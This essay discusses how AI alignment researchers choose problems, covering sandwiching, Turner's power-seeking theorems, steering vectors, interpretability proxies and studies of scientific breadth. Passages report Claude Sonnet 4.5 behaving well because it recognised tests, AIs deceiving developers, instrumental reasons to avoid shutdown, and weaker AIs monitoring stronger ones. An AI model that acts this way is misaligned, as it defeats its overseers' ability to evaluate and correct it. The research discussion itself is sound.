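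When Cotra made the proposal, she said her foundation was unsure whether to make it a priority, but a reader at OpenAI wrote that it resembled work already under way there. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues tried a simple form of sandwiching, in which people answered difficult multiple-choice questions by talking to an unreliable chatbot. People using the chatbot did better than either they or the chatbot did alone. By 2023 Ngo was listing scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors, among the three most promising kinds of alignment research. Cotra had to look for subjects in which GPT-3 might know more than its users. Such subjects are easy to find with today's models, so the small problem she posed is now an ordinary one. This is about as good as the evidence for transfer gets, and it concerns the choice of problem more than any solution.

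### What newcomers hear

Ngo comes closest to recommending specialisation. He advises people entering AI governance to choose one relevant topic and try to become an expert on it. He lists about two dozen, including how to detect data centres and how to make AI chips keep records that reveal any tampering. He expects people who know one topic in detail to branch out gradually to neighbouring ones. They can do broader strategy research later, but he writes that starting with it is a bad plan.

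For technical alignment, he ranks a good mentor first, followed by hands-on work with quick feedback. He tells junior researchers to assume that conceptual research is useless until it leads to code or a theorem, and that they will have to produce these themselves. For people interested in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, he recommends a starter's guide and a list of 200 concrete open problems, both by Neel Nanda, a researcher in that area. Newcomers can also repeat a published experiment, then try to improve on it. Other advice for junior researchers is to avoid plans such as "come up with gaps in the evals space" (evals are tests of what AI models can do or tend to do), because such a plan can take up several months of high-level thinking without producing anything.

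Most of these reasons are about learning and have little to do with vague comparisons. They need a weaker kind of transfer than the argument built on Yudkowsky's essay does. The newcomer with the honesty test might find that the 18.75% figure has no bearing on superintelligence, yet still learn how to choose a denominator and add a control, which are useful skills for whatever problem comes next.

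They don't tell anyone which problem to choose. Ngo says to decide mainly by personal fit, meaning what a person is good at and enjoys. *The Shortest Path Between Scylla and Charybdis*, another piece of advice for alignment researchers, takes nearly the opposite view. It warns that someone who picks an irrelevant topic because it suits them will have no impact, and would do better working at a disadvantage on an approach that could succeed. It caricatures overly concrete research as a person exhaustively investigating one language model and learning nothing that applies to AGI. Ngo's rule is probably better for a first project of a few months, since the main product is a more skilled researcher. The rule is harder to defend for work that lasts years, and Ngo himself tells researchers to look hard for the core reasons why a direction should succeed, because mathematics and complicated algorithms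 can hide their absence.

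## The case for breadth and for starting from the whole problem

Alex Turner, one of the two critics of the work on AIXI-tl, spent most of his PhD on two well-bounded alignment subproblems and proved 281 theorems. In 2022 he wrote that he should have left both subproblems much sooner. The advice to pick one subproblem depends on the claim that such work transfers, and Turner came to think that most of his work didn't.

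### Turner's theorems

One of his subproblems was impact measures. A designer who can't list every way a cleaning robot might ruin a room can perhaps penalise the robot for making any large change. Turner's measure, attainable utility preservation, penalised the AI for changing its ability to achieve a set of random goals. It worked in tiny grid worlds and later in larger, messier simulations.

The other was why so many goals give an AI a reason to seek power. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and reach any of three others. If its goal ranks the four states at random, one of those three will rank highest 75% of the time, so staying on is best under most goals. Turner proved general versions of this for optimal policies, which earn as much reward as possible.

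In 2019 Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, suggested that Turner draw an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable because he wouldn't have known where to put some of the problems, and he decided to read more papers first. He later called this a rationalisation. He wrote that nobody ever feels ready to draw the picture, and that he had kept to familiar, clearly defined work because proving theorems felt good.

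A reader who had also moved on from impact measures asked why Turner regretted his research on power. The reader often sent the paper to people at DeepMind, who took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older essays. Turner replied that he couldn't plausibly imagine a future history saying that alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking. The reader found this plausible, since others might use the formalism to build systems with less reason to seek power. Turner's test is harsh, and he admitted that it can make almost any research look small.

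His later complaint was more specific. By October 2024 he sometimes fantasised about retracting the main paper, because it treats reward as the AI's goal, and a trained network may not pursue its reward at all. The theorems are still true, but in his view the assumption that connected them to real systems failed, and a more careful proof wouldn't have exposed it.

Turner still values specific thinking. In the same retrospective, he recommends always asking for a concrete example. A friend who says "I'm terrible at dating" gives you little to work with, but you can analyse the evening when the friend met Alice at a party and ran out of things to say. Turner applies the rule to himself, quoting an abstract sentence he wrote about how an AI's values might bargain with each other. He could find no example of what it described, and concluded that he didn't really know what he was talking about.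 So he would probably agree with nearly everything in *The Virtue of Narrowness* and still tell his younger self to choose a different problem.

Turner's next project complicates this lesson. In January 2023 he was studying a small network that moves a mouse through mazes towards cheese. He found a direction in the network's internal activity that he could subtract to make the mouse ignore the cheese. Researchers call this a steering vector. After seeing it work on a few mazes, he gave a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models, and he and his colleagues used it to change what GPT-2 wrote. Dozens of papers followed. Turner could try the maze result on a language model, even though a mouse in a maze sounds further from superintelligence than a theorem about power does. He had no comparable way to try out the theorems, because no real system behaves optimally in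 a complicated world.

### Which work survives

In February 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a general argument against small contributions. A hard problem usually has a main bottleneck, and in his view a solution to a subproblem is worthless unless it is still useful after somebody solves that bottleneck.

Suppose a town wants a way across a river but hasn't decided between a bridge and a tunnel. An engineer could start by designing the bridge's cables and might do it very well, but that work would be wasted if the town dug a tunnel. Counting how many people want to cross each day would help either way. Both questions are equally narrow, so the engineer can't use narrowness to choose between them.

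Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied that many fields don't have one big central problem. People who make AI systems more capable work separately on better data, optimisers, attention mechanisms and chips, and their gains mostly multiply. If four teams each make training 10% more efficient, the total gain is about 46% (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46), and no team needs to know what the others did. He thought medicine, mechanical engineering, education and computer chess were similar.

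Wentworth answered that these are fields in which somebody has already solved the central problem, leaving only small pieces. Greenblatt pointed out that people often don't notice when this has happened. Many researchers didn't recognise that deep learning had solved its central problem, and perhaps some still don't. So it can be reasonable to bet on existing methods even when they don't obviously suffice.

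A mechanical engineer in the discussion disputed one of Greenblatt's examples, saying that the bottleneck in designing a new surgical robot is usually working out the requirements, such as which tools the robot must hold and how far it must move. Even the best design will be wrong if it is based on the wrong requirements. But the engineer agreed that robotics as a whole looks more like a collection of small advances, with one or two bottlenecks in any five-year period. At the time, the bottlenecks were machine vision and batteries; some years earlier, they were processors and motors.

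Wentworth and Greenblatt eventually found that they disagreed about the future. Wentworth thinks it obvious that AI will change fundamentally before superintelligence, so that most of today's alignment techniques won't apply. He also argues that people can't leave the problem to AIs doing the research, because they would get "slop", work that looks fine on a shallow review but isn't. Greenblatt doubts that anyone needs a new paradigm before AIs can replace human researchers, and he thinks people could judge those AIs partly by how well they reason about other things. He guessed that careful use of current methods might cut the risk of handing over to superintelligence to perhaps 25%, and said someone could persuade him it was considerably lower. Wentworth found this hard to imagine.

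Greenblatt is right that Wentworth's argument doesn't hold for every field. "Worthless" is also too strong, since people sometimes find the bottleneck by working on a nearby problem. But a researcher can use Wentworth's question without accepting his forecast. The newcomer who measured how often a chatbot abandons correct answers could ask what would remain useful if future AIs didn't chat. A way to tell whether a system still stores an answer it has abandoned might remain useful, though the 18.75% figure probably wouldn't.

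### Breaking whole proposals

Yudkowsky had been harsher about the field's choice of problems than Wentworth was. In *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he writes that almost everyone in AI safety works on "problems on which they can appear to succeed", and that when they publish a paper claiming success, the field can't tell whether they made real progress. He also doubts that hiring brilliant people from other sciences would help much, because they may have become brilliant in fields where results quickly show who is right. Ngo recommends quick feedback to beginners because it makes success easy to see, which is much the same reason Yudkowsky distrusts it here.

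His technical argument is that solutions found in weaker AIs may not transfer to dangerous ones. Some problems, such as an AI behaving well in order to deceive its developers, may appear only in AIs that are already dangerous. Researchers can try to produce such a problem early, in a weaker system, but this helps only if they foresaw the problem, produced it in the right form, and found a solution that still works in the stronger system. If each of these has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three go right for any one problem is about 34%. Yudkowsky also expects people to get only one attempt with the first sufficiently dangerous system.

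The technical argument is better than the one about motives. Yudkowsky's account of motives fits a researcher who publishes a success whether or not the success is real, so by the standard of his own 2007 essay it doesn't exclude much. He does say he would ultimately be satisfied by a powerful AGI that carries out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, but that test is for a finished system and doesn't show how to grade this year's work on a subproblem.

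Since then Yudkowsky has mostly argued for stopping the development of superintelligence. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, calls for an international halt.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts as tsvibt, also thinks stopping AGI research is more important than solving alignment, but in November 2025 he published advice for people who want to try anyway. He tells beginners to play "Builder/Breaker", in which you propose a design for a safe AI and then look for the fundamental reason it can't work. He advises them to do this mainly with full proposals. People who practise only on components, he writes, won't learn about shell games, by which he presumably means proposals whose hard part is always in whichever component nobody is looking at.

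Suppose someone proposes using a trustworthy AI assistant to check a more powerful AI's plans. A person working on the checker can assume the plans are honest and readable, while a person working on the powerful AI can assume the checker will catch bad plans. Each component may look fine, but someone who has to break the whole proposal will ask how a weaker system can recognise a bad plan it doesn't understand, which neither specialist has answered.

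Benson-Tilsen recommends breaking about five proposals, doing something else, then inventing one or two more and breaking those. He also tells people to alternate between detail and large questions, such as what elements an alignment solution needs. Large questions are harder, so the answers should stay provisional, but a wrong assumption does more damage the longer it goes unexamined. He suggests trying a very broad lesson when an idea fails. For example, someone who decides that a chess program is too simple to teach them about minds should consider whether the same is true of anything that isn't mind-like enough.

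He wrote this in a day and says he offers no evidence for it. His authority rests on about a decade of work on a problem that he hasn't solved, and he doesn't know whether his mentoring succeeded. The advice is still sensible for a beginner's first weeks, because breaking five proposals takes little time and Turner's experience suggests what can happen to someone who postpones it. It is less clear that a beginner could keep it up for years without a mentor or a result to show. Benson-Tilsen warns readers that funding and positions are scarcer for this kind of work. He also tells them to practise "the twelve virtues", almost certainly a reference to Yudkowsky's list.

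### A stated goal and a proxy

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a way to work on small problems while keeping the large one in mind. A project should have a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help AGI go well, and a proxy task, something researchers can measure on today's models. Researchers should ask whether success at each proxy would make them believe they had made progress towards the goal. If it wouldn't, they need another proxy.

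Nanda's team takes its main example from Anthropic. When the company tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The goal was to stop future models from behaving differently when tested, and Sonnet 4.5 was among the best available stand-ins for them. Nanda's team notes that the vector might have contained something related to misalignment and so caused the bad behaviour it seemed to reveal. They don't think it did, but researchers have to check for this.

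Google DeepMind's team learned to care about proxies after working without them. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few understandable features. Researchers measured how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original activity, and they improved that number without knowing what it implied. They learned more when they tested a prediction that detectors built from these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and found that the detectors mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders useful for finding things nobody was looking for, but now spends less time on them. In the Sonnet case, a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best.

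A proxy can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only a model writing "I should lie now" would score perfectly on a careless test and miss every competent liar. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more precisely that success on a proxy supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the proxy and fail the goal. For example, two detectors could each catch 95% of the lies in a test, even though one responds to what the model believes and the other to hesitant wording that happened to accompany the lies. Nanda's team asks researchers to test on different data and keep looking for ways their proxy could differ from the goal. That would help here, but researchers can't test on the future models they care about.

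Other researchers dislike the demand for a stated goal. A commenter called Richard, almost certainly Ngo, wrote that it is nearly impossible to say in advance how the most important discoveries will matter, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. He thought that asking for results within ten years steers people away from deep science. Rohin, almost certainly Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, answered that the vast majority of progress comes from people making modest improvements. Richard then clarified that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought engineering might reduce the risk, but only with luck he would rather not rely on.

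Google DeepMind's team concedes some of this. It wants part of the field to follow curiosity, and it asks only that exploratory projects end with a test, which can be as simple as correctly predicting the effect of an intervention. Newton could have passed such a test by predicting the Moon's acceleration. He would have had more trouble showing signs of success after about two weeks, which the team also suggests looking for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, lists pragmatic interpretability as one of six approaches and treats none of them as best for every purpose.

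### Knowing many fields

A person doesn't need broad knowledge to start from the whole alignment problem, and someone who knows six sciences can still choose a useless subproblem. Turner also regretted some of his breadth. He had studied topology and geometry partly because he felt obliged to know as much as Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris.

A commenter who was evidently Shlegeris felt bad about this. Shlegeris knew more science than Christiano, but Christiano knew far more computer science, and whenever Shlegeris offered an analogy from science, Christiano already knew the same fact from mathematics or computing. Soares had learned a lot of physics and told Shlegeris that it hadn't helped his research much. Shlegeris advised studying mainly what seems relevant and spending some time on whatever is exciting. These are anecdotes, but they come from people you might expect to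 defend their own education.

There is much more data on published science. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, studied 17.9 million papers. They looked at every pair of works in a paper's reference list, noted which journals the two came from, and compared how often researchers cited those journals together with how often chance would produce the pair. The result is a z-score:

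z = (observed count − expected count) ÷ standard deviation.

If chance predicts 100 joint citations for a pair, with a standard deviation of 20, and the pair has 300, then z = 10 and the pair is conventional. A negative score means the pair is rarer than chance predicts. For each paper they took the median score, which shows how conventional its typical pair is, and the score at the 10th percentile, which shows whether it has some unusual pairs. They then counted "hits", the 5% of papers with the most citations after eight years.

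| Typical pair | Some unusual pairs? | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than in most papers | Yes | 9.11 |
| More conventional than in most papers | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional than in most papers | No | 2.05 |

The best mixture is a very conventional paper with a few surprising references, which doesn't much resemble the work of someone who dabbles in everything. Only 6.7% of papers had this mixture, so it accounts for about 6 of the 50 hits in a typical thousand papers.

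The study is weak evidence about how to train an alignment researcher. It measures reference lists, and an author can get an unusual reference from a colleague. Unusual pairs of references appeared in 49.7% of papers by three or more people and 36.1% of papers by one person, so two specialists who talk to each other may do as well as one generalist. Citations also depend on what other researchers noticed, so they are a poor measure of good alignment work if, as Yudkowsky complains, alignment researchers notice the wrong things.

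Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, studied people instead of papers. When the Soviet Union collapsed, its mathematics suddenly became available to mathematicians elsewhere, and some areas gained much more from it than others. The mathematicians hadn't chosen when or where the new knowledge would arrive, so the researchers had something close to an experiment for comparing how specialists and generalists did in areas that sped up and in areas that didn't.

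An earlier version of the study found that generalists did best where change was slower and that specialists gained an advantage as it sped up. In a 2017 abstract, the same researchers explain that specialists risk reusing familiar ideas in familiar ways, but when new ideas arrive quickly, they are better placed to see which ones matter.

Because AI changes very fast, this probably favours specialisation for someone who studies the internals of new models, where each release brings behaviour that nobody has examined. It is weaker evidence about the older questions, such as how to give an AI a goal that refers to the outside world, where new results have not arrived in comparable numbers. The mathematicians also had an advantage over anyone in alignment, because they could check the proof when a Soviet theorem arrived.
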